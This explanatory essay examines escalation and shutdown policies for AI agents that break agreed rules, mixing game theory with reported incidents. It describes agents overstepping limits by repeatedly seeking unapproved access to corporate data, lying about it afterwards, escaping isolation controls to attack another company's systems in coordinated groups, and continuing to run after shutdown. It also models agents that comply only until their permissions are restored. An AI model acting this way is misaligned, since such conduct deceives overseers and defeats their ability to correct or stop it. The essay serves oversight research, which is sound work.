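# How to respond when an AI agent is shown to have broken its agreed rules: shutdown and escalation policies

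## The overseer's decision and the game used to study it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with limited human supervision. Its overseer is the person, company or authority that can let it continue, restrict it or shut it down. The overseer permits the agent to operate on condition that it keeps to the agreed behaviour, meaning the conduct the overseer has required of it. A deviation is any act that departs from that conduct. An escalation policy specifies in advance which deviations lead to tighter limits, which lead to shutdown, and who decides.

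An overseer that learns of a deviation can carry on as before, restrict the agent by reducing its permissions or reviewing its work more closely, or stop. Several US banks have recently restricted their internal agents as a precaution, without having suffered an incident, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They cap how long an agent may work without a break, keep passwords and records out of its reach, and prepare backups in case they have to shut one down. OpenAI chose to stop in September 2026, pausing training of its latest models amid mounting reports of agents going rogue, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), which relays the news from the Associated Press.

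### Three questions about a breach

The right course depends on whether the agent broke its rules, what the violation shows about how the agent will behave later, and what response would have prevented the violation. People tend to treat these as one question, although the answers can be very different.

According to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, the security company NewCore found that two agents running Grok Bot, xAI's assistant, had tried 31 times in five days to reach corporate email, calendars, chat and code repositories without their owners' approval. One employee turned down the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and the bot said it would stop offering. The attempts resumed the next morning. When asked about them, the bot said it had made no requests and had been idle overnight. The agent's own account was therefore worthless as evidence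 of whether it had deviated. NewCore knew of the attempts only because its staff's agents work through a gateway, which passes on a request once the user approves it. The gateway had blocked all 31.

The cause of the attempts determined what they showed about later conduct. xAI traced them to a built-in feature that checks connected apps without waiting for a message from the user. If that is right, an overseer should expect more attempts for as long as the feature runs, whatever the bot promises in conversation, and few or none after someone switches it off. Four refusals had not prevented further attempts, and the gateway kept the data safe but did not stop the bots from trying. A setting that turns the feature off would have prevented the attempts. xAI has since added one for organisations, though the feature stays on by default.

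Deciding whether an agent deviated requires a definition as well as a log. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, covers "control incidents". These are significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to define the task or keep humans in charge. An action can qualify without harming an outsider. But the definition excludes cases where an agent follows malicious text planted by an attacker (a "prompt injection"), because on this reading the attacker instructed it. Investigators therefore need to know something about the cause before they can classify the event. It seems cleaner to count every departure from agreed behaviour as a deviation, whether or not the agent was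 hijacked, and to ask about the cause separately.

The cause of a violation matters because it affects how likely the agent is to break the rules again. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, the software around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters) and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. One incident can involve several at once. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger after reading a malicious web page, the page is a contextual factor, and poor filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor. A system factor stays with the agent and can cause a whole class of incidents wherever it works, while a contextual factor may disappear when the agent moves to a different task. Ezell and colleagues want investigators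 to have activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools so that they can tell these causes apart. Even with that information, the cause may remain uncertain. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined badly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent.

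After a deviation, nobody can observe what would have prevented it, and hindsight makes the answer look more obvious than it was. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore measures diagnosis after a failure and live oversight as separate tasks. In the live task, an AI supervisor watches another agent work in a simulated back office without knowing whether it will succeed. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor either allows it or replaces it with another. The supervisor can intervene only once per run and cannot talk to the agent. Intervening on an agent that would have succeeded counts against the supervisor, as does letting a mistake through. An overseer deciding how to respond after a deviation can make the same two errors.

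### The running example

A small repeated game with fixed numbers makes the trade-off exact. At the start of each period, the overseer chooses Continue, Restrict or Stop. The agent observes the choice and then complies or deviates, and both sides receive their payoffs. Stop ends the game permanently, and neither side receives anything further. In each pair of payoffs below, the overseer's comes first, and p is the chance that the agent deviates in the coming period.

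| Overseer's choice | Agent complies | Agent deviates | Overseer's expected payoff | Least the overseer can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | (2, 1) | (−8, 4) | 2 − 10p | −8 |
| Restrict | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 1.5) | 1 − 2p | −1 |
| Stop | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. They represent a situation in which an unrestricted agent is the most useful when it complies and the most damaging when it does not. Restricting the agent gives up half the benefit and removes seven-eighths of the loss. The agent's payoffs summarise which act it tends to choose when several are open to it, not what it feels or wishes.

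Continue yields 2 with probability 1 − p and −8 with probability p, so its expected payoff is 2 − 10p. Restrict yields 1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, so its expected payoff is 1 − 2p. Continue is better than Restrict when 2 − 10p exceeds 1 − 2p, which happens when p is below 0.125. Restrict is better than Stop, which is worth 0, when p is below 0.5. An overseer who maximises expected value therefore continues when p is below 0.125, restricts when it is between 0.125 and 0.5, and stops when it is above 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, Continue is worth −1, Restrict 0.4 and Stop 0.

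Without Restrict, the overseer would choose only between Continue and Stop, and would switch to Stop at p = 0.2, where 2 − 10p reaches zero. With Restrict available, the overseer abandons Continue at a lower p and stops only at a much higher one. An agent with a one-in-three chance of deviating is still worth keeping on restricted terms. The calculation assumes that p is the same under Continue and Restrict. If restriction made deviations less likely as well as less harmful, the range of p in which Restrict is the best choice would widen at both ends.

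The overseer can also choose without using p. The security payoff of an action is the least it can yield, whatever the other player does, and the maximin rule is to choose the action with the highest security payoff. The security payoffs in the last column of the table are −8, −1 and 0, so maximin selects Stop. It does so at every p, even when the chance of a deviation is one in a thousand. This protects an overseer who has no basis for estimating p, but one who has a good basis loses everything the agent would have contributed.

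### Strategies, threats and the future

So far we have taken p as given. To explain where it might come from, we have to treat the agent's act as a choice too. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another that knows more about its own actions than the first party does. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies that theory to AI and warns that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. The agent in our example is simpler and responds to payoffs, so conclusions about it apply to real systems only to the extent that those systems respond to payoffs too.

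Apt and Simon set out the standard concepts in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022). In a game in stages, the players move in turn, and the game can be drawn as a tree whose branches are the possible moves. A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every point at which the player might have to act, including points the plan would never reach. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

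Suppose the game lasts a single period and the overseer knows the agent's payoffs. After Continue, the agent gets 4 by deviating and 1 by complying. After Restrict, it gets 1.5 by deviating and 0.5 by complying. The agent deviates in both cases, so the overseer gets −8 from Continue, −1 from Restrict and 0 from stopping, and it stops. This reasoning from the last move to the first is called backward induction. Both sides get 0, although Continue followed by compliance would have given the overseer 2 and the agent 1, because the agent cannot commit to complying.

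If p is below 1, the reason may be that the overseer is unsure whether it faces an agent with these payoffs, since some agents might comply regardless. Or the agent may expect that deviating now will leave it worse off in later periods, in which case the overseer's announced response starts to matter.

Carrying out an announced response may not be in the overseer's interest. Suppose the overseer promises to stop for good after any deviation. The agent deviates anyway, and the overseer puts p at 0.3 based on the evidence. Restricting is now worth 0.4 and stopping is worth 0, so the overseer would rather break its promise. An agent that foresees this has little reason to heed the threat. A Nash equilibrium can still depend on such a threat, because the overseer never has to carry it out as long as the agent complies. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter requirement, subgame perfection,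 to rule out empty threats. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

The equilibrium path is the course of play that results if everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. Anything else is off the path. When an agent's equilibrium strategy is to comply, a deviation is off the path and has probability zero in the equilibrium, so the overseer can't use Bayes' rule to update on it. The overseer still has to form some view of what happened and what will happen next, which game theorists call an off-path belief.

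Repeating the game is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both sides know which period is the last, the agent will deviate in it, so the overseer will stop before it, and the agent then has nothing to lose by deviating one period earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Apt and Simon analyze the closely related centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of their six-move version, the first player stops at once and the players receive 1 and 0. They would have received 6 and 5 by continuing to the end. Apt and Simon note that critics sometimes cite this result as an objection to subgame perfect equilibrium.

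The running example avoids the problem by having no fixed last period, so it needs a way to add up payoffs that may go on without end. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of 1 in every period is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, if the overseer always chooses Continue and the agent always complies, the game is worth 20 to the overseer and 10 to the agent. If p stays the same in every period whatever the overseer does, discounting multiplies the values of Continue and Restrict by the same factor, so the thresholds stay at 0.125 and 0.5. Discounting matters for the agent's decision, because δ determines how heavily the loss of future periods weighs against the 3 extra points the agent gains by deviating today.

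### What the example leaves out

The game has only one agent, but in practice many agents can break rules together. In July 2026, during an internal security test, agents run by OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Tests of single agents can miss what a group will do, and an overseer that multiplied separate values of p would have greatly underestimated the chance of hundreds deviating together.

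Stopping a group is also harder than stopping one agent. When an "orchestrator" agent assigns work to sub-agents, they may keep running after the overseer shuts the orchestrator down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the orchestrator pass the shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit so that any left running stop on their own.

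In the example, Stop always works and yields exactly 0. If the agent could resist shutdown, the outcome of stopping would be uncertain, and maximin might no longer favour it. Using 0 also assumes that the overseer can manage without the agent, which is the purpose of the banks' backup plans. Stop is also final in the game, whereas in practice many stops are pauses with a restart condition, which sets out what must be shown before the agent gets its permissions back.

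The game's most serious omission is irreversible harm, because a deviation lowers the overseer's payoff by 8 and the next period then starts afresh. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists actions for which a fresh start is unrealistic: emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to production databases, and code released to live systems. Reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk would be unacceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that restoring a system to an earlier state works only if there is a safe state to return to, and that a kill switch with preset triggers works only for events that someone foresaw.

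Damage that recurs can greatly lower the threshold for leaving Continue. If L is the loss from a deviation under Continue, the overseer should prefer Continue to Restrict when p < 1/L, which is 0.125 when L is 8. If the damage of 8 recurred in every later period, the total loss at δ = 0.9 would be 80, and the overseer should leave Continue once p passed 0.0125. The case for Restrict then depends on whether the restrictions block the irreversible acts, since the −1 in the table is based on the assumption that they prevent most of the harm.

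## What a deviation tells the overseer about later conduct

In the running example, the overseer's choice depends on p, the chance that the agent deviates in the coming period. Suppose the overseer has established that the agent deviated in the last period but doesn't know why. If the deviation was a mistake, p may be close to 0. If the agent broke the rules on purpose and will do so again whenever it can, p is close to 1. An established deviation can therefore justify either Continue or Stop, depending on its cause.

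Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. The overseer can use it to find the chance that an agent that deviated is a persistent rule-breaker: the probability that an agent is a persistent rule-breaker and deviates, divided by the probability that an agent deviates for any reason. If every agent complies in equilibrium, both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

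Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, explains the difficulty in terms of information sets. An information set is a group of points in the game that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. An overseer that sees a deviation but not its cause is at an information set with two points, one where the agent slipped and one where it acted deliberately. The best response differs between them, so the overseer needs a probability for each. The equilibrium does not provide these probabilities, because it assigned zero probability to play reaching either point.

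Subgame perfection, the requirement that rules out empty threats, is little help here because it tests strategies only from points where the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far. Games of incomplete information have no such points after the start (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 2*, from an MIT game theory course). Game theorists have therefore had to add assumptions about why people, or agents, make moves they were not supposed to make.

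### The deviation as a slip

Selten addressed this gap in his own concept in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), which introduced a stricter requirement now known as trembling-hand perfection. Any player may "tremble", so every possible move has at least a tiny probability of happening by mistake. Each player's strategy must remain a best response to some pattern of these rare mistakes by the others. Because no move has probability zero, Bayes' rule can be applied after any move.

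If a deviation was a tremble, the agent still intends to comply, p stays about where it was, and the overseer should continue. But this holds only if the tremble affected a single decision, so the overseer still has to find out whether it did. Wolitzky points out that a tremble can also affect the choice of a whole plan, and then "all bets are off" about future play. An AI agent that misreads one request has made an error in a single decision. A setting that keeps producing violations, such as the feature xAI blamed for Grok Bot's repeated attempts to reach company data, is more like an error in the plan.

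Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs an explicit part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every information set, including those that are never reached if everyone follows the strategies. Every decision must be optimal for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every move has positive probability, as the probabilities of unplanned moves shrink to zero.

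Consistency can leave the overseer's belief wide open. Suppose that 1% of agents are persistent, meaning that they would keep deviating once they had started, and that the other 99% are ordinary and would go back to complying. In equilibrium, both kinds comply today. Now let a persistent agent deviate today with a small probability a, and an ordinary agent with a small probability b. After a deviation, the chance that the agent is persistent is

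0.01a / (0.01a + 0.99b).

If a and b shrink to zero together, this value depends only on their ratio. It is 0.01 if they are equal, about 0.17 if a is 20 times b, and about 0.91 if a is 1,000 times b. Other ratios produce every other value between 0 and 1, and the definition of sequential equilibrium gives no reason to prefer any of them. The theory requires the overseer to have a belief about the cause and to act sensibly on it, but the relative frequency of the two kinds of tremble has to come from outside the theory.

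### The deviation as a purposeful act

Forward induction starts from the opposite presumption. A player who sees an unexpected move should look for a rational purpose behind it, and treat it as a mistake only if there is none. The idea is associated with Kohlberg and Mertens, who asked in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. They listed three conditions that seemed necessary: backward induction, the repeated elimination of dominated strategies, and invariance, which means roughly that redundant changes to a game's description should not change its solution.

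Wolitzky gives an example in which the first player can end the game at once and receive 2, or enter a second stage. In that stage, the first player chooses Up or Down while the second player chooses Left or Right. Up and Left give the first player 4 and the second player 1. Down and Right give them 1 and 4. Any other combination gives both of them 0. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, the second player would respond to entry with Right, expecting Down, so the first player ends the game at once. But a player that enters and then chooses Down gets at most 1, having given up a certain 2. So if the first player has entered, it must be planning to choose Up, and the second player should choose Left.

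An agent that follows its payoffs and expects to be restricted permanently after a deviation has a reason to deviate today only if it plans to deviate again. At δ = 0.9, always complying under Continue is worth 10 to the agent. If it deviates once and then complies under restriction, it gets 4 now and 0.5 in every later period, for a discounted total of 8.5. If it keeps deviating under restriction, it gets 1.5 in every later period, and the total is 17.5. An overseer that accepts this reasoning should put p near 1 after a deviation and stop.

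The conclusion depends on what response the agent expected. If it expected the overseer to carry on as before, deviating once and then complying would be worth 13, which is already more than 10. The deviation would then be weaker evidence of what the agent plans to do next. An overseer that has published an escalation policy can infer more from a breach, because it knows what response the agent had reason to expect.

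Milchtaich notes that a detected deviation can be a sign of another that nobody could observe. If the detected deviation makes sense only as part of a larger plan, the overseer has reason to search the agent's earlier work for other parts of that plan.

Forward induction can, however, lead an overseer to infer an implausible amount from behaviour. Wolitzky discusses a game in which one player can destroy 2.5 units of its own payoff before the two players try to coordinate. Destroying them would make sense only if that player intended to hold out for its favourite outcome, so the other player would give way. Since the first player could get its way by destroying the units, the argument goes, choosing not to destroy them must also signal that it intends to hold out, and it gets its best outcome without destroying anything. Wolitzky calls the argument slick, but warns that it depends on the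 order in which one eliminates strategies. The overseer should ask whether the agent could plausibly have reasoned in the way the inference assumes.

The two approaches are not always separable. Govindan and Wilson prove in *On Forward Induction* that, in two-player games with perfect recall, invariance and a strong form of backward induction together imply forward induction. To be consistent, someone who accepts both conditions must therefore interpret unexpected moves in these games.

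### Can a deviator still be rational?

An overseer who treats a deviation as a slip trusts the agent's future decisions just after it has made one it wasn't supposed to make. As Rabinowicz recounts in *Backward induction in games* (2000), critics have claimed since the late 1980s that the assumptions behind backward induction are implausible or even incoherent.

A three-move centipede game from Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, illustrates the argument. Player 1 moves first and third, player 2 moves second, and each move is to stop or continue. If player 1 stops at the first move, it gets 2. If player 2 stops at the second, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 3. If player 1 stops at the third, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1, and if it continues, they get 3 and 5.

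At the third move, player 1 would rather have 4 than 3, so it stops. Player 2 anticipates this and stops at the second move to get 3 rather than 1. Player 1 therefore stops at the start. But suppose player 1 continues instead. Player 2 expected player 1 to stop at the third move because it assumed player 1 was rational, but a rational player would have stopped at the start. If player 1 is more than 50% likely to continue again, player 2 does better by continuing too.

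The economist Ken Binmore concluded that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation, and he regards this as generally accepted. Philip Reny made a related objection to sequential equilibrium. He saw no reason for the other players to believe that someone who has deviated will act optimally afterwards (Cao and Dang, 2025, *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium*). His alternative keeps Kreps and Wilson's consistent beliefs but requires a player's strategy to be optimal only at points that the strategy does not rule out. It places no restrictions on what others may infer about a deviator's later play.

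In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann defended backward induction by proving that play reaches the backward-induction outcome if the players' rationality is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), he showed that a weaker assumption is enough for that game. The first player stops immediately if it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach.

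In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul also reject the claim that such paradoxes discredit common knowledge of rationality. They argue that the paradoxes come from confusing the conclusions of an analysis with assumptions about behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players make the same choice, but that does not mean that if one switched to cooperating, the other would too.

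Aumann's theorems and Binmore's objection are largely compatible because they concern different moments. Aumann shows that, under his assumptions, the deviation does not happen. The overseer must respond after it has happened, when at least one of those assumptions must be false, and the theorems do not show which. Balkenborg and Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, show that backward induction requires only that each player know the players are rational at later decision points, not that they were rational at earlier ones. It is therefore coherent to keep trusting a player that has deviated, but that trust needs a separate justification. The theory of trembles provides one by assuming that mistakes are isolated.

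In *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, Rothe accepts that attributing deviations to trembles is logically consistent, but questions whether it plausibly describes real behaviour. Even if an agent is rational, in this debate that means only that it chooses what is best by its own payoffs, which does not guarantee the compliance the overseer needs. In the one-period version of the running example, a perfectly rational agent deviates.

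### Responding without settling on a cause

Milchtaich objects to the freedom that sequential equilibrium leaves in choosing off-path beliefs. He imagines a $1 bill that is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow box. The seller knows which box it is in and offers to sell that information to a buyer, who can open only one box. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is less strict than sequential equilibrium, any price from 0 to 50 cents can be the equilibrium price. If it is 10 cents, for instance, the buyer would take any other price as a sign that the money is in the blue box, and would open that box without paying. The only reason to assume the buyer holds this belief is that it keeps the price at 10 cents.

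Milchtaich's alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires a strategy to be optimal under every reasonable explanation of how play reached its current point. Each explanation is a minimally sufficient set of unplanned moves. Adding the set to the equilibrium strategies makes the situation possible, and removing any move from the set makes it impossible again. Each such set yields one belief through Bayes' rule. A player may rule out an action only if some other action does at least as well under all of these beliefs. Milchtaich proves that a strategy profile passes this test exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium under every belief system that Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition allows.

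With the ordinary and persistent agents described earlier, a deviation has two minimal explanations, which are that an ordinary agent deviated or that a persistent one did. Under the first explanation, the coming period is worth 2 to the overseer if it chooses Continue, 1 if it chooses Restrict and 0 if it chooses Stop. Under the second, the values are −8, −1 and 0. Continue is best under the first explanation and Stop under the second. Restrict is never best, but it beats Stop under the first and Continue under the second, so the overseer cannot rule out any of the three responses. Because no response is optimal under both explanations, this game has no agnostic sequential equilibrium in which every agent complies, judged on that period alone.

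Milchtaich acknowledges that agnostic equilibria do not always exist. In one of his examples, there is none even though one player has a move that is best whatever the other does, because no reply by the other player is optimal under every explanation. He therefore extends the concept to sets of strategies, which can leave some responses unspecified. In that example, the extended solution still predicts what happens, since the unspecified reply is never needed. In the boxes example, it leaves 50 cents as the seller's only possible payoff. But a solution that leaves replies open is less useful to an overseer that has already seen a deviation and must choose a reply.

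Information about the agent's incentives can resolve the deadlock. Milchtaich considers a standard game in which a player, who may be weak or strong, chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and an opponent then decides whether to challenge him to a duel. In one equilibrium, both types choose beer. The strong type could only lose by switching to quiche, so the opponent can reasonably infer that a player who chooses quiche is weak. Once the belief that he is strong is ruled out, the equilibrium passes the agnostic test. Similarly, if an overseer can show that one kind of agent had nothing to gain from the breach, it can rule out that kind. But this doesn't help with slips, which by definition serve no purpose.

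Another limitation of the minimal explanations is that, by construction, they never imply future departures from the equilibrium strategies. (Consistent beliefs in general lack this property. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that such beliefs may not fit any single conjecture about what the opponents are doing.) We predicted further deviations above only because we had already given the persistent agents a plan to repeat them. An overseer that never considered such agents would not discover them by this method.

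### Treating past moves as evidence of a plan

In Seven's historical equilibrium, a past move can change what a player expects next even if that move had probability zero. Each player chooses a complete plan for the game and "interaction weights" that make some combinations of moves more likely to occur together. A formula turns these choices into a joint probability for every way the game could unfold. When a player observes a move, it puts that move into the formula and recalculates the chances of what comes next. Because the weights are always positive, the calculation works even when the observed move had probability zero.

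In the three-move centipede game above, each player chooses a weight between 1 and 2. The product of the two weights multiplies the odds that player 1 continues at the third move, given that player 2 continued at the second. In the equilibrium where play continues, both players choose 2, so the odds are multiplied by 4. Once both players have continued, this raises player 1's probability of continuing at the third move from a baseline of 1/5 (odds of 1 to 4) to 1/2 (even odds). Continuing is then worth 3 on average to player 2, the same as stopping. Player 1 expects 8/3 from entering, more than the 2 it would get by stopping immediately.

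The game also has historical equilibria in which player 1 stops immediately, and changing the payoffs can eliminate the cooperative one. In another of Seven's examples, player 1 gets 100 by stopping immediately, 200 by stopping at the third move and only 40 by continuing to the end. Even the maximum product of 4 is too small to overcome that temptation, so player 1 stops immediately. The same happens in centipede games with a fixed total payoff if backward induction strictly favours stopping at every move. Seven reports that people in experiments also tend to stop early when the total is fixed and cooperate more when it grows.

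How much the players learn from the past depends on the interaction weights, which Seven assumes rather than estimates. If the product were 1, the probability would stay at 1/5 no matter what had happened. Historical equilibrium therefore shows how an agent's record could bear on its future conduct, for better or worse, but not how strongly. Seven and Milchtaich both study abstract players whose payoffs are part of the description of the game, and neither models AI agents.

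### Slip or intent in the running example

An overseer can avoid the zero-probability problem by admitting from the start that any agent might deviate. Suppose it believes there is a 1% chance that the agent always deviates. Otherwise the agent is ordinary and deviates only by accident, with the same probability s in each period. After one deviation, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agent always deviates as

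q = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99s).

The chance of a deviation in the coming period is then p = q + (1 − q)s. The table gives the results for four slip rates.

| Slip rate of ordinary agents (s) | Chance that the agent always deviates (q) | Chance of a deviation next period (p) | Value of Continue | Value of Restrict | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 | −7.10 | −0.82 | Stop |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.51 | −3.07 | −0.01 | Stop, narrowly |
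| 5% | 0.17 | 0.21 | −0.10 | 0.58 | Restrict |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.63 | Restrict |

Before the deviation, Continue was the best choice in all four cases. A single deviation calls for a harsher response if the agent is of a normally reliable kind than if it is of an error-prone kind, because reliable agents make so few mistakes that an accident is an unlikely explanation. An error-prone agent's mistakes reveal less about its intentions, but that does not make it a better agent to employ.

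With a 1% prior, p after a deviation is at least about 0.18 at any slip rate, so Continue is never the best choice. But if the overseer initially puts only a 0.1% chance on the agent being one that always deviates, and ordinary agents slip 5% of the time, p after a deviation is about 0.07 and the overseer should continue. An overseer can estimate slip rates from the logs of similar agents doing similar work. It will usually have much less evidence about how common persistent rule-breakers are, so it should check whether a different estimate of the prior would change its decision.

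The overseer can also learn from what the agent does next. At a slip rate of 5%, a second deviation in a row would raise p, the probability that the agent deviates next time, from 0.21 to about 0.81, and the overseer should stop the agent. If the agent complied instead, that would prove it doesn't always deviate, and p would fall to 0.05.

The chance to learn more about an agent can justify keeping it even when p is 0.91. The table's Stop verdict counts only the coming period. Suppose the overseer restricts the agent for one period as a trial, with an expected loss of 0.82. If the agent complies, which has a 9% chance, the overseer learns that it is ordinary, and continuing with it indefinitely is then worth 19.9 at δ = 0.9. This adds about 1.61 after discounting by one period and multiplying by the 9% chance, so the trial is worth about 0.79, compared with 0 for stopping. But the trial works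 only because the bad agent in this example deviates every time, and a bad agent that complied under restriction and deviated after getting its permissions back would pass.

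## Assuming the worst after a deviation

The value of p after a deviation depends on how often ordinary agents slip and what share of agents persistently break rules, and the overseer may know neither. The deviation is also a reason to distrust any figures the overseer has, because they are part of the same set of beliefs about the agent that led it to expect compliance.

Maximin depends only on what each response guarantees, so it doesn't require these figures. An overseer usually knows its own losses better than it knows the agent. In the running example, maximin selects Stop, which guarantees 0.

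Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out other practical advantages of maximin. A player can find its maximin strategy from its own payoffs alone, whereas equilibrium reasoning also requires the opponent's. Maximin also avoids a coordination problem. One of their games has two equilibria; one gives the players 4 and 2, and the other gives them 3 and 5. If each player picks at random between its two equilibrium strategies, their choices fail to match half the time and both get nothing, so each averages 1.75. Maximin guarantees each of them 2. An overseer whose agent has just deviated has reason to suspect that they were not playing the same equilibrium.

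### What a failed prediction shows

The case for maximin is strongest in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An opponent that pursues its own interest also does the other player as much harm as it can, so assuming the worst is the same as assuming a competent opponent. In these games, maximin strategies are also Nash equilibrium strategies.

The running example is not zero-sum, because the two sides get 3 in total when the agent complies under Continue and nothing under Stop. Hurting the overseer is therefore a different goal from pursuing the agent's own payoff, and a deviation does not show which goal the agent has.

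*One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) describes a small game in which maximin goes wrong for this reason. The first player has a safe move that guarantees 1. The other move leads to the game's only Nash equilibrium, but would leave the first player with 0 if the second player made a particular reply. Maximin recommends the safe move, even though the second player could make that reply only by harming himself, which Ismail compares to shooting himself in the leg.

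A player can also depart from the predicted strategy without being hostile or foolish. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) notes that an opponent who looks irrational may simply have a different model of the game, or may have calculated a different equilibrium. An AI agent could likewise be mistaken about what the overseer permits. It would then deviate wherever its view differed from the overseer's and comply otherwise, without trying to cause the overseer losses.

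The worst case does not require malice, because an agent that deletes a production database by mistake does its overseer as much harm as one that does so on purpose. The objection to maximin is therefore that it treats the worst outcome as certain, when a failed prediction only makes that outcome more likely than the overseer thought.

### Which later moves to guard against

One way to moderate maximin is to leave some moves out of the worst case. Seven does this in what he calls cautious backward induction. The player specifies a set of moves that others might make later, then applies maximin to only the outcomes that could follow if everyone chose from that set. If the set contains every possible move, this is ordinary maximin.

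Suppose player 1 can stop and receive 1, or continue and let player 2 choose between L, which gives each of them 2, and R, which gives −1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. Under ordinary maximin, player 1 stops, because continuing could lead to R and a payoff of −1. Player 2 does better with L than with R, so Seven leaves R out of the set, and player 1 continues.

Seven studies payoff ties. When a player is indifferent between two moves, backward induction cannot determine which one it will make, and the game may have several solutions. In his two-node example, player 1 can stop and receive 2, or continue and leave the last move to player 2. Player 2 gets 3 from either of its moves, but player 1 gets 0 from one and 3 from the other. Backward induction can therefore support either stopping or continuing, depending on which move player 1 expects. A cautious player 1 stops and takes the 2, because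 continuing could leave it with 0. No one in this game has broken an agreement, and Seven does not study what a player should infer when someone does.

He considers three rules for choosing the set:

- Actionwise caution admits every move that is part of some backward-induction solution at the point where a player makes it, even if the resulting sequence mixes moves from different solutions.
- Recursive caution admits the same moves, plus any that the cautious rule itself recommends at a later point.
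- Recursive-consistent caution admits only the moves that the cautious rule recommends at later points.

All three rules recommend stopping in the two-node case, but they disagree in longer games. In a four-move version, player 1 can stop at the start and receive 2.5. Actionwise and recursive caution both recommend this, because some combination of later moves would leave player 1 with 0. Recursive-consistent caution recommends continuing, on the assumption that player 2 will also be cautious and stop at the next move, which would give player 1 a payoff of 3. Player 1 also continues at this point in every backward-induction solution. Seven proves that recursive-consistent caution never recommends a move that backward induction rules out, whereas the other two rules can.

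If we add a fifth move at the start of the game, player 2 moves first and can stop for a payoff of 0.5. Under actionwise caution, the least it can get by continuing is 1, so it continues. Recursive caution allows that player 1 may cautiously stop at the next move, which would leave player 2 with nothing, so player 2 stops.

None of the three rules helps the overseer in a single period of the running example, because the agent strictly prefers to deviate and there are no ties. Seven shows that when backward induction allows only one move at every point, all three rules agree with it, so the overseer stops in this example.

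The result would be different if complying were the agent's best choice, for instance because it expected a deviation to end its work for good. The overseer could then leave deviations out of the set and continue. But the overseer would have left out the first deviation for the same reason, and the agent still made it. To leave out further deviations, the overseer needs an explanation of the first one that does not also apply to the next.

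Technical controls are a firmer basis for ruling out some of the agent's moves, because they can make an outcome impossible whatever the agent intends. Under Restrict, the overseer still loses 1 if the agent deviates. If tighter controls prevented that loss and left the overseer even slightly better off than with no agent, the security payoff of Restrict would be above 0, and Restrict would replace Stop as the maximin choice.

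### Counting only the breaches that pay

Ismail's optimin criterion applies a similar restriction to agreements. A player's worst case under an agreement is the least that player would receive if the other side either kept the agreement or profited by breaking it. An agreement satisfies the criterion if no alternative would improve one player's worst case without reducing another's.

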